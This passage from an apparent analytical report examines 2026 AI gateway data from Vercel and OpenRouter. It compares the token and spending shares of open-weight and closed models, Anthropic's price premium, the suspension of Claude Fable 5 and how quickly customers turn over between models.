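| August | 56% | 14% | 0.13 | 64% |

### The price of an average open-weight token

The relative price in the fourth column is the average price of an open-weight token divided by the average price of any other token on the gateway. It follows from the two shares. If open-weight models have a share v of tokens and a share s of spending, their average price is s/v times the gateway average. Everyone else's is (1 − s)/(1 − v) times the gateway average, so

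relative price = (s/v) ÷ ((1 − s)/(1 − v)).

In August, open-weight models accounted for 14% of spending and 56% of tokens, a ratio of 0.25, while closed models accounted for 86% of spending and 44% of tokens, a ratio of 1.95. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives open-weight tokens a relative price of 0.13. A closed token therefore cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one, the same figure Vaughan-Nichols calculated from Vercel's data.

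The ratio reflects what customers bought, so it can move without any lab changing a price. For instance, Vercel found that the average price of closed models' tokens rose by about 12% in June. OpenAI's share of tokens fell from 12.5% to 10.3% that month while its share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, because customers sent it less text but used more expensive models. That shift alone made open-weight tokens look cheaper by comparison.

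Vercel counts only four open-weight labs, which affects the spending shares less than the token shares. In July the four largest closed labs took 89% of spending and the four open-weight labs took 8.6%, leaving about 2.4% for everyone else. Even if all of that went to Qwen, Step and other uncounted open-weight models, the open-weight share of spending would have been about 11%.

Heise online reported that open-weight models' token share was above 70% in the autumn, but there is no matching figure for their share of spending. The formula can give a range. With 70% of tokens, open-weight models would account for 19% of spending at June's relative price of 0.10, 28% at July's 0.17, and about 23% at August's. At August's relative price, they would need about 89% of the gateway's tokens to reach half of its spending.

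### Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2

Between April and June, open-weight models nearly tripled their share of tokens while their share of spending stayed under 4%. In July, their share of spending more than doubled. Vercel attributes more than 90% of that growth to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's.

Moonshot's share of spending quadrupled to 2.3%, a gain of about 1.7 percentage points. The four labs together gained about 4.7 points, so Z.ai must have gained at least 2.5. DeepSeek's share of spending barely changed, although its models processed a quarter of all tokens. Its cheapest model, V4 Flash, costs a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token. It accounted for nearly a fifth of July's tokens but only about 1.2% of spending.

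These figures also give a minimum price for K3 and GLM 5.2. DeepSeek's average rate is at least that of its cheapest model, so eleven times DeepSeek's average is at least eleven-sixteenths, or 69%, of the gateway average. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model Anthropic sells, costs just over two-thirds of the gateway average. So in July, developers paid at least about as much per token for the two new Chinese models as for the cheapest Claude.

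The new models were still far cheaper than Anthropic's best. Vercel put GLM 5.2 at about a fifth the price of Claude Opus 4.8. But open-weight models were no longer nearly free. The price gap at the top of the market was even narrower by September, when Mozilla found the best open model priced at 60% of the closed leader.

K3 became a significant source of spending within two weeks of its release. On the last full day of July, it ranked eighth on the gateway by tokens, and its average request was as large as Opus 4.8's. Vercel concludes that K3 and GLM 5.2 are the first open-weight models to do a meaningful share of the work that used to go only to closed labs. The spending supports part of this, since customers who only wanted cheap tokens could have bought DeepSeek's for less than a tenth of the price. It doesn't show how many customers would otherwise have paid for Claude.

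The relative price fell again in August, from 0.17 to 0.13, which suggests that the open-weight tokens added that month were mostly cheap ones. If July's total tokens and total spending are each set at 100, and tokens are assumed to have grown by 45% in August, then open-weight tokens rose from 36 to 81. The average price fell by 23.2%, so total spending rose to 145 × 0.768 = 111, and spending on open-weight tokens rose from 8.6 to 15.6. The 45 extra open-weight tokens cost an extra 7, or about 16% of July's average price each. Assuming growth of 29% or 59% instead hardly changes the result.

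That is more than twice the price of V4 Flash but far below the 69% minimum for K3 and GLM 5.2. If prices held steady and the added tokens were a mix of these cheap and expensive kinds, at most about a sixth were the expensive kind. So the August jump in token share probably came much more from DeepSeek or similarly priced models than from the two models that had driven July's spending. Counting cheap models that Vercel had previously left out could have had a similar effect.

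### Anthropic's premium

Anthropic's share of spending stayed between 61% and 65% from April to August, and Kitson reports that it had been at least 61% in every month since December. In April, when Google had the largest share of tokens on the gateway, Vercel reported that Google received 21% of spending and OpenAI 12%.

Vercel calculates that in July the average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from every other lab. The published shares confirm it. Anthropic had 65.1% of spending on 29.8% of tokens, and everyone else had 34.9% on 70.2%:

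(65.1 ÷ 29.8) ÷ (34.9 ÷ 70.2) = 2.18 ÷ 0.50 = 4.4.

The premium had been 3.4 in June. Vercel attributes part of the increase to the return of Claude Fable 5, an expensive model that accounted for 13.2% of the gateway's spending in its first month back. But most of the increase came from lower average prices at other labs. After allowing for the 13.6% fall in the gateway's average price, Anthropic's average price per token was nearly the same in July as in June, while the average for everyone else fell by about a quarter. Much of that fall came from customers choosing cheaper models. OpenAI's average price per token, for example, fell 42% in a month because so much of its new traffic went to GPT-5 Nano. Without Fable 5, Anthropic's average would presumably have fallen somewhat too.

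Kitson doesn't give Anthropic's token share for August. It was almost certainly 30% or less, in which case Anthropic's 64% share of spending implies a premium of at least 4.1. If the token share was about 20%, as roughly estimated above, the premium was about 7.

Vercel says customers kept paying Anthropic because cheap models cannot yet do the work they need. The clearest case is coding agents, the gateway's largest use by tokens. DeepSeek handled nearly a third of coding tokens in July, yet Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money spent on coding.

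A customer may also save money by paying more per token. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a research note for the investment-data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) compared the cost of finishing a job to a fixed standard of quality. Rolfes estimated that Opus 4.8 completes a representative agentic business task for about $2.56, and judged it the best model for the money despite a price near the top of the market. A model with a tenth of the price per token saves nothing if it needs ten times as many tokens, counting failed attempts, to do the same work. How often that happens depends on the task and the quality the customer requires. A personal assistant that only sorts emails may work equally well on either model.

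Spending data cannot show whether customers stay with a model for its quality or out of habit. A team that has spent months adjusting its instructions and tests to Claude might keep using it even after a cheaper model became good enough. The events of August are some evidence against habit, because a large group of Anthropic's customers switched models very quickly when a cheaper Claude suited them.

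### From Fable 5 to Opus 5

Fable 5's share of the gateway's spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, according to Kitson. Customers spent less than half as much on the model as in July, unless total spending grew by more than a third. The teams that cut back switched most often to the cheaper Opus 5, which reached 22.5% of all spending.

The comparison counts teams rather than tokens, so it doesn't establish where most of Fable 5's tokens went. But Anthropic kept most of the money, since its share of spending fell only from 65.1% to 64% in a month when one of its most expensive models lost more than eight points.

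Former Fable 5 users can account for only a small part of Opus 5's 22.5%. If every token that left Fable 5 had moved to Opus 5 at half the price, the 8.3 points that Fable 5 lost would have added only about four to Opus 5. Most of the rest probably came from older Claude models. Anthropic's models other than Fable 5 and Opus 5 made up 36.6% of the gateway's spending in August, compared with as much as 51.9% in July.

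In the August edition, before these figures came out, Vercel wrote that "Cutting costs on Anthropic means leaving Anthropic". That was true for teams seeking the cheapest models, because Anthropic had nothing to compete with GPT-5 Nano or V4 Flash. It was soon out of date for teams paying Fable 5's price, which could save money by switching to another Claude model. The teams that switched evidently cared about price, which counts against the idea that Anthropic's customers ignore it. They may have preferred another Claude model because their instructions and tests already worked with one.

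### GPT-6 Astra and the autumn releases

In September, Anthropic's strongest new competition for spending on the gateway came from another closed lab. Kitson reports that GPT-6 Astra accounted for 7.7% of the gateway's spending over its first twelve days, even though it costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra at the same price, and it accounted for 3.7%. Twice as many teams used Astra as Fable 5.1.

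After the first two days, Astra accounted for 28% to 39% of spending on OpenAI's models. If Astra's 7.7% of the gateway's spending was at most 39% of OpenAI's total, then OpenAI's share of all spending was roughly 20% (7.7 ÷ 0.39) or more. In July its share was about 13.5%, which follows from its doubled volume and lower average price. A costly closed model thus helped OpenAI increase its share of spending while open-weight models were taking most of the tokens.

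Anthropic's share of spending, which had long been above 60%, may have fallen below that in September. If open-weight models had at least 19%, the low end of the range above, and OpenAI had 20%, at most 61% was left for Anthropic, Google and the other closed labs. Google and the fourth large closed lab, probably xAI, together had about 10% in July, and a similar share in September would put Anthropic below 60%. But this combines two estimates, one of which covers only the days after a major release, when many teams were trying out the model.

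OpenAI's range of prices is wider than the average gap between open-weight and closed models. In the first half of September, Astra and Sol accounted for 71% of the spending on OpenAI's models but 27% of the tokens. Luna and Nano accounted for a ninth as much spending and more than twice as many tokens. An average token from Astra and Sol cost more than eighteen times as much as one from Luna and Nano, while in August an average closed-model token cost 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one. A company that moves routine work from Sol to Nano can save a larger share of its bill than the open-weight average would suggest, without using an open-weight model.

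More models came out that autumn, and by 2 November Databricks was listing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on its own gateway. The comparison between Astra and Fable 5.1 covers only two weeks in September, so it can't be assumed to hold for the rest of the season.

### Was closed-model spending "in freefall"?

Customers of Vercel's AI Gateway spent about 30% more on closed models in July than in June. Closed models' share of spending fell from about 96% to 91.4%, but total spending grew by 37% (1.37 × 91.4 ÷ 96 ≈ 1.30). These figures do not support the remark by Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, on 21 July that spending on closed models seemed to be "in freefall".

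The next table scales spending so that June's total is 100. OpenAI's July figure uses the 13.5% estimate above. The third row is the rest of the four largest closed labs' combined 89% share.

| Lab | Spending in June | Spending in July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 61 | 89 | up 46% |
| OpenAI | 16 | 18 | up about 15% |
| Google and the fourth large closed lab | 18 | 14 | down about 20% |
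| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai | 4 | 12 | about tripled |
| Everyone else | 1 | 3 | about tripled |

About 76 cents of every additional dollar spent on the gateway in July went to Anthropic, and 21 cents went to the four open-weight labs. The fall of a fifth in one month was almost certainly at Google, and it was steep enough that someone watching Google's figures could have called it a freefall. Vercel names Google as the main reason the large closed labs' combined share dropped from 95% to 89%.

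Spending had also grown in the months before July. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), the June edition of its index, reports that tokens grew by 20% in May and spending by 43%. Spending then rose by 27% in June. Combined with July's increase, this means that customers spent about two and a half times as much in July as in April. Even after subtracting the open-weight labs' 8.6%, spending on closed models more than doubled over that period.

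Rauch may have been looking at daily data. The live leaderboard shows only percentages, so a closed lab can lose share there while its customers spend more. Moonshot had released K3 five days before the remark, which would have pushed the closed share down. July's total could also be strong despite a real drop in the last third of the month, but only if closed-model spending had been even higher in the first three weeks.

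The point is less certain for August, when closed models' share of spending fell another five points, to 86%. Kitson does not say how much total spending grew that month, but spending on closed models would have fallen from July only if that growth was below about 6%. Total spending had grown by at least 27% in each of the previous three months. Even if spending on closed models did fall, a share of 86% is hard to describe as a collapse.

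### What list-price spending can measure

Vercel values every request at the lab's published price, so its spend share gives expensive tokens more weight than cheap ones. This helps in comparing how customers divide their work. A team that sends a million tokens to Opus has made a bigger commitment than one that sends a million to V4 Flash, but both count equally in the token share. Private discounts don't affect the spend share, so its month-to-month changes come from changes in use or in public prices.

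The method does not show what customers paid. Large customers of closed labs often negotiate discounts, which makes the closed share of actual payments smaller than Vercel's estimate. The possible error has limits, though. If every customer of a closed model had paid 30% below list price in August, and every customer of an open-weight model had paid in full, the open-weight share of payments would have been

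14 ÷ (14 + 0.7 × 86) = 19%.

With a 50% discount, it would have been 25%. Discounts of this kind cannot explain why the models with 56% of tokens had such a small share of spending.

Databricks uses a similar method for what it calls "wallet share" and warns that the figure is "not what Databricks bills". Payment records are a different kind of evidence. For example, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) used spending data from the American finance company Ramp to calculate that businesses' AI spending rose by 1.65% in October.

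A lab's revenue can differ from its spend share for other reasons. Customers who buy a model through a cloud platform may pay the platform, which then pays the lab on private terms. If an inference provider runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the lab that trained it may receive nothing. When teams bring their own keys, Vercel does not collect the estimated sums, so the total is not Vercel's revenue either.

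Spending is an even weaker guide to profit, which also depends on what the tokens cost to produce. A lab that charged $10 for a batch of work requiring $4 of computing would have $6 left for training and salaries. A lab that charged $1 for a batch requiring $1.20 of computing would lose 20 cents on each sale, and would lose more money as its share of spending grew. Vercel's figures don't include computing costs, so we can't tell from them which labs make money on each sale and which lose it.

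Spend share can also understate the effect of open-weight models on their competitors. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that these models "don't need to win market share to set the price", because customers can use them to bargain with closed labs. If Anthropic gave a large customer 20% off to stop it moving to GLM 5.2, Anthropic would earn less, but Vercel would still record the same spending at list price.

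## Which teams and tasks changed models

The average price of a token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July because customers sent more of their traffic to cheap models, not because the models' prices fell. When Vercel recalculated July's average with June's mix of models, it came out about the same as in June.

### Separating prices from the mix of models

An invented example with two models shows how the calculation works. Each model costs the same in both months.

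| Invented model | Price per million tokens | Tokens in June | Tokens in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 50 million | 64 million |
| B | $2 | 50 million | 96 million |

In June each model has half the tokens, and in July A has 40% and B has 60%. The average prices per million tokens are

June: 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $2 = $6.00;

July: 0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $2 = $5.20, a fall of 13%.

The fixed-mix average combines July's prices with June's shares. Here it is still $6.00, so the change of mix explains the whole fall. If A's lab had instead cut its price to $8.40 and customers had kept dividing their tokens equally, the actual average and the fixed-mix average would both have been $5.20, and the price cut would have explained the whole fall.

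The mix can change without any customer changing models. If one company used only model A and another used only the cheaper model B, the average price would fall if the second company's usage grew faster. New customers who start on a cheap model have the same effect. Kimi K3 launched in mid-July and had no share of June's mix, so all its traffic counts as a change of mix in the calculation. Vercel attributes the entire decline to what companies "chose to route", which is accurate only if routing includes all of these cases.

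The average price fell by another 23.2% in August, which left it a third below June's level (0.864 × 0.768 = 0.66). Kitson gives no fixed-mix figure for August, but at July's prices the rise in the open-weight share would by itself have lowered the average by about 24%, as calculated earlier. A change of mix therefore probably explains most of August's fall too. Kitson calls that fall the third monthly decline in a row, while Vercel described June's price as flat. Both descriptions fit, because spending grew by 27% in June and volume by 29%, so the price fell by about 2%.

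### Teams moved in both directions

To find out whether existing customers switched, Vercel looked at the thousands of teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July. Three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix, and three in five changed at least a quarter. A team that sent 70% of its tokens to Claude and 30% to DeepSeek in June, then split them equally in July, would presumably have changed a fifth of its mix.

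This is direct evidence that many teams use different models from one month to the next. It doesn't show how many moved to open-weight models, since replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5 also changes the mix. The mix can also change without anyone deciding to switch models. If a company runs its support assistant on one model and its coding agent on another, its mix shifts when its programmers use the coding agent more.

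The threshold of 10 million tokens is also low for teams that use agents. OpenRouter reported an average of 86,200 tokens per agentic request in October, and at that rate a team would reach the threshold with about 116 requests in a month. A team with so few requests could change a quarter of its model mix in an afternoon of testing.

The same teams' costs per token changed a great deal between June and July, but in both directions. Only one team in six ended July within 5% of its June cost. A quarter of the teams cut their cost by more than 30%, and another quarter paid at least 20% more. The median team's cost fell by only 2.9%.

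The median counts every team equally, while the gateway's average gives more weight to teams that use more tokens. The average fell nearly five times as far as the median in July, so a typical customer saw little of the saving. It came disproportionately from heavy users, from fast-growing users of cheap models, or from teams too new to be in the sample.

Vercel found that the teams making large cuts had usually started well above the gateway's average price, and that those paying more had usually started below it. Expensive users may have been economising while cheap users discovered tasks that needed better models, but regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern anyway. A team that spent June testing an expensive model has an unusually high cost that month and will probably have a lower one in July, and a team that ran a large cheap job in June will probably move the other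 way. Vercel could check for this by sorting the same teams by their July cost and looking back at June. If the teams that were expensive in July had mostly been cheaper in June, chance variation would explain much of the pattern.

By August the saving had spread further. Kitson reports that the median cost per token fell 7.6% for teams above the same threshold in both July and August. That is more than double July's figure, but only a third of the fall in the gateway's average.

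Large applications can easily move part of their work to DeepSeek and leave the rest with Claude because they already use many models. Vercel found that in May, most applications with at least a million requests on the gateway used 11 or more models, while most of the smallest used one. In its first edition, Vercel reported an average of more than 30 models for high-volume workloads. Some of this variety may come from products that let their users pick a model, in which case the users do the switching.

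### One in eight enterprise customers

In June, open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens, but Vercel found that only about one in eight enterprise customers ran any of them in production. The 29% covers only four labs, while the customer count covers more, so including the other labs' tokens would widen the gap.

The two figures also describe different groups, since the token share includes small companies and individual developers as well as enterprises. Still, a hypothetical calculation shows how uneven use could be. If one in eight of all the gateway's customers used open-weight models and sent them every request, those customers would have to use an average of 2.9 times as many tokens as the rest to account for 29% of the total. If they sent only half their tokens to open-weight models, they would have to use nearly ten times as many.

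The one-in-eight figure counts the enterprises that use open-weight models and doesn't measure how much they use them. Constellation Research describes these customers as running "at least one" open-weight model, so a bank that uses Qwen to label incoming emails counts the same as a company that has replaced Claude everywhere. Most enterprises on the gateway were not yet running any open-weight models by June.

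Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote in August that "enterprise adoption is still early", even though Vercel has an interest in describing enterprise demand as strong. He wrote this on the day open-weight models reached 62% of tokens, Vaughan-Nichols reports. Rauch's reason was that coding tools, development kits and the software that runs agents still had to become independent of any particular model. For example, a company may be able to switch models in its own code but still depend on a purchased coding tool that works best with Claude.

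Updating the one-in-eight figure for September, when open-weight models had passed 70% of tokens, would help show how widely the shift had spread. If it were still close to one in eight, a small group of customers would have produced most of the later growth, whereas a rise to one in three would mean that adoption had broadened considerably.

### Personal assistants

DeepSeek's gains over Google in July were concentrated in consumer products, especially personal assistants, which handle tasks like answering messages and managing calendars. In June, according to Vercel, Google had 57% of personal-assistant tokens and 54% of education tokens, but less than 2% of coding-agent tokens. Its share of personal-assistant tokens then fell by more than half in a month.

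That is a loss of at least 28 percentage points. Vercel reports that most of it went to DeepSeek, whose share of assistant traffic more than tripled, so DeepSeek must have gained at least 14 points there. Its share of the whole gateway rose by only about 2.4 points. If personal assistants make up more than about a sixth of the gateway's tokens, DeepSeek must have lost share in other tasks, unless the mix of tasks changed.

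Personal assistants are likely to change models quickly. They handle many routine requests, and a company that offers one cheaply or for free has a strong reason to reduce the cost of each request. The owner of a popular assistant can also move all its users to a new model at once.

Prices in consumer and business products diverged at about the same time. The table uses Vercel's June figures. Its last row covers agents that do internal company work, such as processing invoices, and probably overlaps with the row for business products.

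| Use | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price relative to the gateway's average (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for businesses | 46% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Products for consumers | 43% | 26% | 0.6 |
| Back-office agents | 5% | 14% | 2.8 |

A token in a business product therefore cost a little more than twice as much as one in a consumer product. In May it had cost about 60% more, according to Vercel. Such a large change in one month suggests that consumer products moved to cheaper models, business products moved to more expensive ones, or both. Vercel also says that business applications make fewer, more expensive calls, while consumer applications make many cheap ones.

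### Coding and back-office work

DeepSeek accounted for nearly a third of coding tokens in July, compared with a quarter of all tokens on the gateway, so its use was not limited to simple consumer work. Anthropic still received more than 80% of the money spent on coding.

Some steps in a coding task are much harder than others. An agent fixing a bug may read dozens of files, search for a function, run the tests, summarise the errors and then decide how to change the program. A developer could use DeepSeek for the reading and summarising and Claude for the decision, or some teams might use DeepSeek for everything while others use only Claude. Either arrangement could produce the published shares, because Vercel divides traffic by type of application and not by the steps within each task.

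Anthropic's position in high-stakes work hardly weakened over the summer. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index June 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's share of May spending at 70–80% in each of three uses that Vercel considers high-stakes: coding agents, back-office agents and tools that generate applications. In June its share was at least 72% in each. DeepSeek's token volume grew rapidly, but DeepSeek took little of that spending.

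Back-office agents cost the most per token. Vercel reports that in July their share of spending was about 2.5 times their share of tokens, compared with 2.8 times in June. The gateway's average price also fell, to 0.864 of its June level, so the price of a back-office token seems to have dropped by about 23% (2.5 ÷ 2.8 × 0.864 = 0.77). Rounding in the June shares makes that figure uncertain, but companies may have begun to economise on this work too.

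The high price probably reflects the cost of errors. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, correcting the mistake can cost far more than the tokens did, so a company will pay for a better model. Vercel also argues that a task's share of cost indicates how expensive a wrong answer is. Its figures for coding don't fit this well, because it classes coding agents as high-stakes but found in May that they, like personal assistants, were cheap per token. Most of a coding agent's tokens are cheap input, so the average token can be cheap even when the finished job is expensive and important.

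### Jesse Zhang on discovery and production

Jesse Zhang co-founded Decagon, which sells AI agents for customer support. He reportedly expects closed labs to keep the work of finding out what AI can do for a business, while open models take over proven tasks that run every day for real customers.

Decagon itself followed this path. According to ZenML's *Building Production AI Agents at Enterprise Scale with Open Source Models*, the company first relied on the leading labs' models, then moved 90% of its workflows to open models it had fine-tuned. It also set up an internal group, Decagon Labs, to build them. Customer support suits this approach because a company can use its thousands of similar conversations to train a smaller model and check its answers. Zhang therefore has experience with the approach, but also has a business that depends on it.

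DeepSeek's growth in personal assistants fits the same explanation, because that work is routine and high-volume. Specialised models like Decagon's may also be more common than they appear in Vercel's data, because a company that trains its own model can run it on rented hardware without sending requests through a gateway.

Coding and back-office agents fit Zhang's account badly. Companies use them to do real work, and in June Anthropic received at least 72% of the spending on each. His rule holds only if such agents count as discovery, which stretches the word too far. Closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano also compete for routine production. Many teams tried GLM 5.2 as soon as it appeared, so discovery also takes place on open-weight models.

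Vercel offers a different explanation, in which buyers first decide how good a model the task requires and then choose by price among the models that are good enough. This accounts better for the money that stayed with Anthropic and for the success of cheap closed models. Zhang could still be right that companies start a given task on Claude and move it to an open-weight model once they understand it. Testing that would require following the same tasks for several months, because monthly shares don't track individual tasks.

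### GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and the speed of adoption

GLM 5.2's daily traffic grew roughly fiftyfold in the second half of June, doubling about every two and a half days. Its rank is more informative than its growth rate, because any model starts with almost no traffic. Vercel ranked it eleventh by tokens in the last week of June and as high as seventh on single days.

Between its launch and the end of June, the number of customers using GLM 5.2 grew much faster than the number of tokens it processed, so the average customer was using it less. This is what one would expect if many teams were trying it on a small scale. Some of them must have stayed or been replaced by heavier users, because the model helped drive the rise in open-weight spending in July.

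Within two weeks of its release on 16 July, Kimi K3 had processed nearly two-thirds of all Kimi tokens, and by the last week of the month its share was 82%, Vercel reports. Yet the older Kimi models lost little traffic.

Teams can try a new model even faster than they can move work to it. Jev, the specialised decision model from TypeSafe AI, reached 10% of the gateway's paying teams within 18 hours in September and almost 13% within a day, according to Kitson. Other recent models had reached less than 7% after a day. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* promotes this as a record. But a team can add a specialised model like Jev to an application without replacing the model it already uses.

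### A half-life of six weeks

*Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November, from Vercel's data, that AI models had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. If half-life here means the time in which a model's share of traffic falls by half, a model with 8% of tokens would have 4% after six weeks and 2% after twelve.

The two findings are consistent with each other. If new models arrive at a steady rate and each loses half its traffic every six weeks, the fraction of all traffic on models less than t weeks old is

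1 − 2^(−t/6).

Over two months, or about 8.7 weeks, this gives a turnover of 63%, compared with 42% using the eleven-week half-life estimated earlier from July's data. Turnover seems to have sped up between July and November, though a few popular releases in the autumn could also explain the difference.

The half-life means different things depending on whether it describes a model's share or its number of tokens. Suppose the older Kimi models processed 100 tokens a day before K3 arrived and 90 afterwards. If those 90 were 18% of the Kimi family's traffic, the family's total would have grown to 500. The older models' share of the family would have fallen by 82% in two weeks, while their traffic fell by only 10%. The gateway's volume grew by 59% in one month, so a short half-life in shares does not necessarily mean that many customers abandoned the older models.

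Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, measured customers instead of tokens and also found high turnover. Between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of customers were still using a model in the fifth month, depending on the model and the customer group. Business software keeps roughly 90% of its customers, on what Tunguz calls an aggressive assumption. A six-week half-life would leave a model with 8% of its traffic after five months, at the bottom of the range Tunguz found. Tunguz also calculated that the leading frontier model keeps its position for 41 days on average. That is one day short of six weeks, but it measures how soon a better model appears, which may differ from how soon customers switch.

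### What fast replacement means for a lab's lead

A lab can keep its customers even if they leave each of its models quickly, as long as it releases good successors. Anthropic received at least 61% of the gateway's spending in every month from December to August, while customers moved from older Claude models to Fable 5 and then to Opus 5. But a lab that falls behind can lose share quickly. If a lab with 30% of tokens released nothing for three months and its models had a half-life of six weeks, its share would fall to about 7%.

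Leads in cheap, high-volume work look the least secure. Google fell from the largest share of tokens in April to fourth place in July, behind Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. DeepSeek took much of the assistant traffic with a very cheap model, and another lab could take it the same way. Even a closed lab could do this, since customers who rent a model for routine work don't need downloadable weights. Anthropic's lead in spending has lasted longer, probably because fewer models can do the work its customers pay for, but GPT-6 Astra's early sales in September suggest that a strong release can threaten that lead too.

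Fast replacement is less of a danger to open-weight models as a group than to any one lab. Moonshot and Z.ai grew in July while DeepSeek's rise slowed, but a customer who switched from one of these labs to another would not have changed the open-weight total. The group loses share only if closed labs release models that are better or cheaper for the same work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

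Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Vercel found that within four days it was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. The US export-control directive described earlier then kept Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July.

The suspension of Fable 5 resembled a natural experiment because customers lost access to the model without choosing to, and researchers could observe how they responded. If customers had moved to open-weight models and stayed there, that would be evidence that unreliable access to closed models was driving the shift.

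When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume went back almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Vercel summarises this as "The work returned; the customers were different." The original customers may have left for other models, perhaps open-weight ones, but these figures alone don't show that.

The figures do not support that conclusion. Customers had only four days to try Fable 5 in June and a whole month in July, so most July users would have been new in any case. If 100 teams used it in June and all of them came back, along with 900 new ones, nine in ten of July's teams would still be new. The statistic gives the proportion of July's users who were new, and what matters here is the proportion of June's users who returned. (With ten times as many teams and the same daily volume, each would have to use less on average, which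 is plausible if many tried the model only once or twice.)

Even if few teams returned, that would not show where the others had gone. Some were probably testing a new release and would have stopped within a week whatever the government did. Others may have gone back to Opus 4.8, which they could still use, or moved to OpenAI. June spending shows no sign of a move to open-weight models, whose share stayed just under 4% while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%.

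The timing is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek had already grown from less than 1% of tokens to 17% in May, before Fable 5 was on the gateway. GLM 5.2 arrived four days after the suspension began and would have attracted users anyway. Open-weight models gained even more share in July and August, when Fable 5 was available. When most Fable 5 users cut back on it in August, more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model.

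The suspension may have influenced companies that never used Fable 5 by reminding them that a government can cut off a closed model at short notice. But every customer on the gateway could have heard about it, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Vercel could test the narrower effect of losing access by comparing teams that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar Opus 4.8 users who had not tried it. If open-weight use rose more among the former Fable 5 users over the next few weeks, that would be evidence that losing access had pushed them towards open-weight models.

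## Traffic on OpenRouter, a second gateway

OpenRouter, a larger rival of Vercel's gateway, also publishes the split of its traffic between open-weight and closed models. According to its annual report, which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests, open-weight models handled 78% of its tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025. These figures are a useful check on Vercel's data because OpenRouter has different customers and classifies models by a different rule.

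### A marketplace for tokens

Routing is OpenRouter's main business, whereas Vercel sells its gateway alongside hosting. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* compares OpenRouter to a broker. OpenRouter passes on each model's price, adds a small percentage fee, and lets inference providers compete to serve the same model. The number of providers grew from 78 to 131 over the year, and in 2026 OpenRouter added about 1.8 new models a day.

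Anyone can sign up for OpenRouter, wherever they host their software, and some models are free. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes its users as mostly developers and others who are eager to be at the frontier. Vercel's customers include more teams running finished products, though the two groups must overlap.

OpenRouter's public catalogue marks a model as open-weight if it has a published Hugging Face identifier. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026) used this mark to sort 358 models and counted 152 as open-weight. The rule applies to each model separately, so it includes the open-weight Gemma, Qwen and Step models that Vercel's four-lab rule leaves out.

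The catalogue's rule can miss an open-weight model if its lab publishes the weights elsewhere or weeks after launch. It also can't classify the "stealth" models that labs test under invented names. One of them, Tinsel Alpha, processed 686 billion tokens in the first week of December, a small amount for OpenRouter. Such mistakes would mostly make the open-weight share look too low.

### When open-weight models passed half

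In OpenRouter's earlier study of 2025 traffic, the open-weight share was about a third by the end of that year, close to the 31% in the new report. The best evidence for the months in between comes from outsiders who added up OpenRouter's daily figures.

*OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) sorts the ten largest labs, each as a whole, into open and closed. Closed labs led 60–40 in March, but open labs led by the same margin by mid-June. A steady change between those dates would have crossed 50% around the start of May. This fits Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026), which reports that by 22 November Chinese models had led in call volume for thirty straight weeks. The first of those weeks ended on 3 May.

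Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, writes that Chinese open models grew from "a small fraction" of usage in March to more than half by summer. That March figure looks too low. CodeSOTA (2026) estimates that six Chinese labs (Xiaomi, Alibaba, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Z.ai and StepFun) already had 52% of tokens in the four weeks to mid-April. Some of those tokens may have come from closed models, because Alibaba, for example, has kept the weights of some of its largest models private.

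*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports a higher figure for early June, with open-weight models accounting for 69.1% of "named" token volume in the latest week. Named volume includes only tokens that the data assign to a particular model. OpenRouter lists more than 400 models, but its public dataset gives daily figures for only the top 50. If Tunguz used that dataset, the 69.1% excludes models outside each day's top 50.

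The effect depends on how much traffic the missing models carried. If they carried 10%, the open-weight share of all tokens could have been between 62% (if all of them were closed) and 72% (if all were open). The 69.1% is therefore a reasonable estimate for one week in early summer, but OpenRouter's own figures of 73% for the week of 9 November and 78% two weeks later are better to quote because they are more recent and cover all tokens.

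### DeepSeek's share of the total

The lead among open-weight labs kept changing. According to Tunguz, DeepSeek led early, MiniMax and Kimi overtook it in late 2025 and early 2026, and new models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek then changed the order again. Yicai Global reported that by late November two DeepSeek models had held first and second place for five weeks.

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* list the ten most-used models over the thirty days to 7 December. The table groups them by lab.

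| Lab | Models in the top ten | Tokens in thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 | 388 trillion |
| Z.ai | 2 | 68 trillion |
| Tencent | 1 | 57 trillion |
| OpenAI | 1 | 33 trillion |
| Anthropic | 1 | 32 trillion |
| Moonshot | 1 | 19 trillion |
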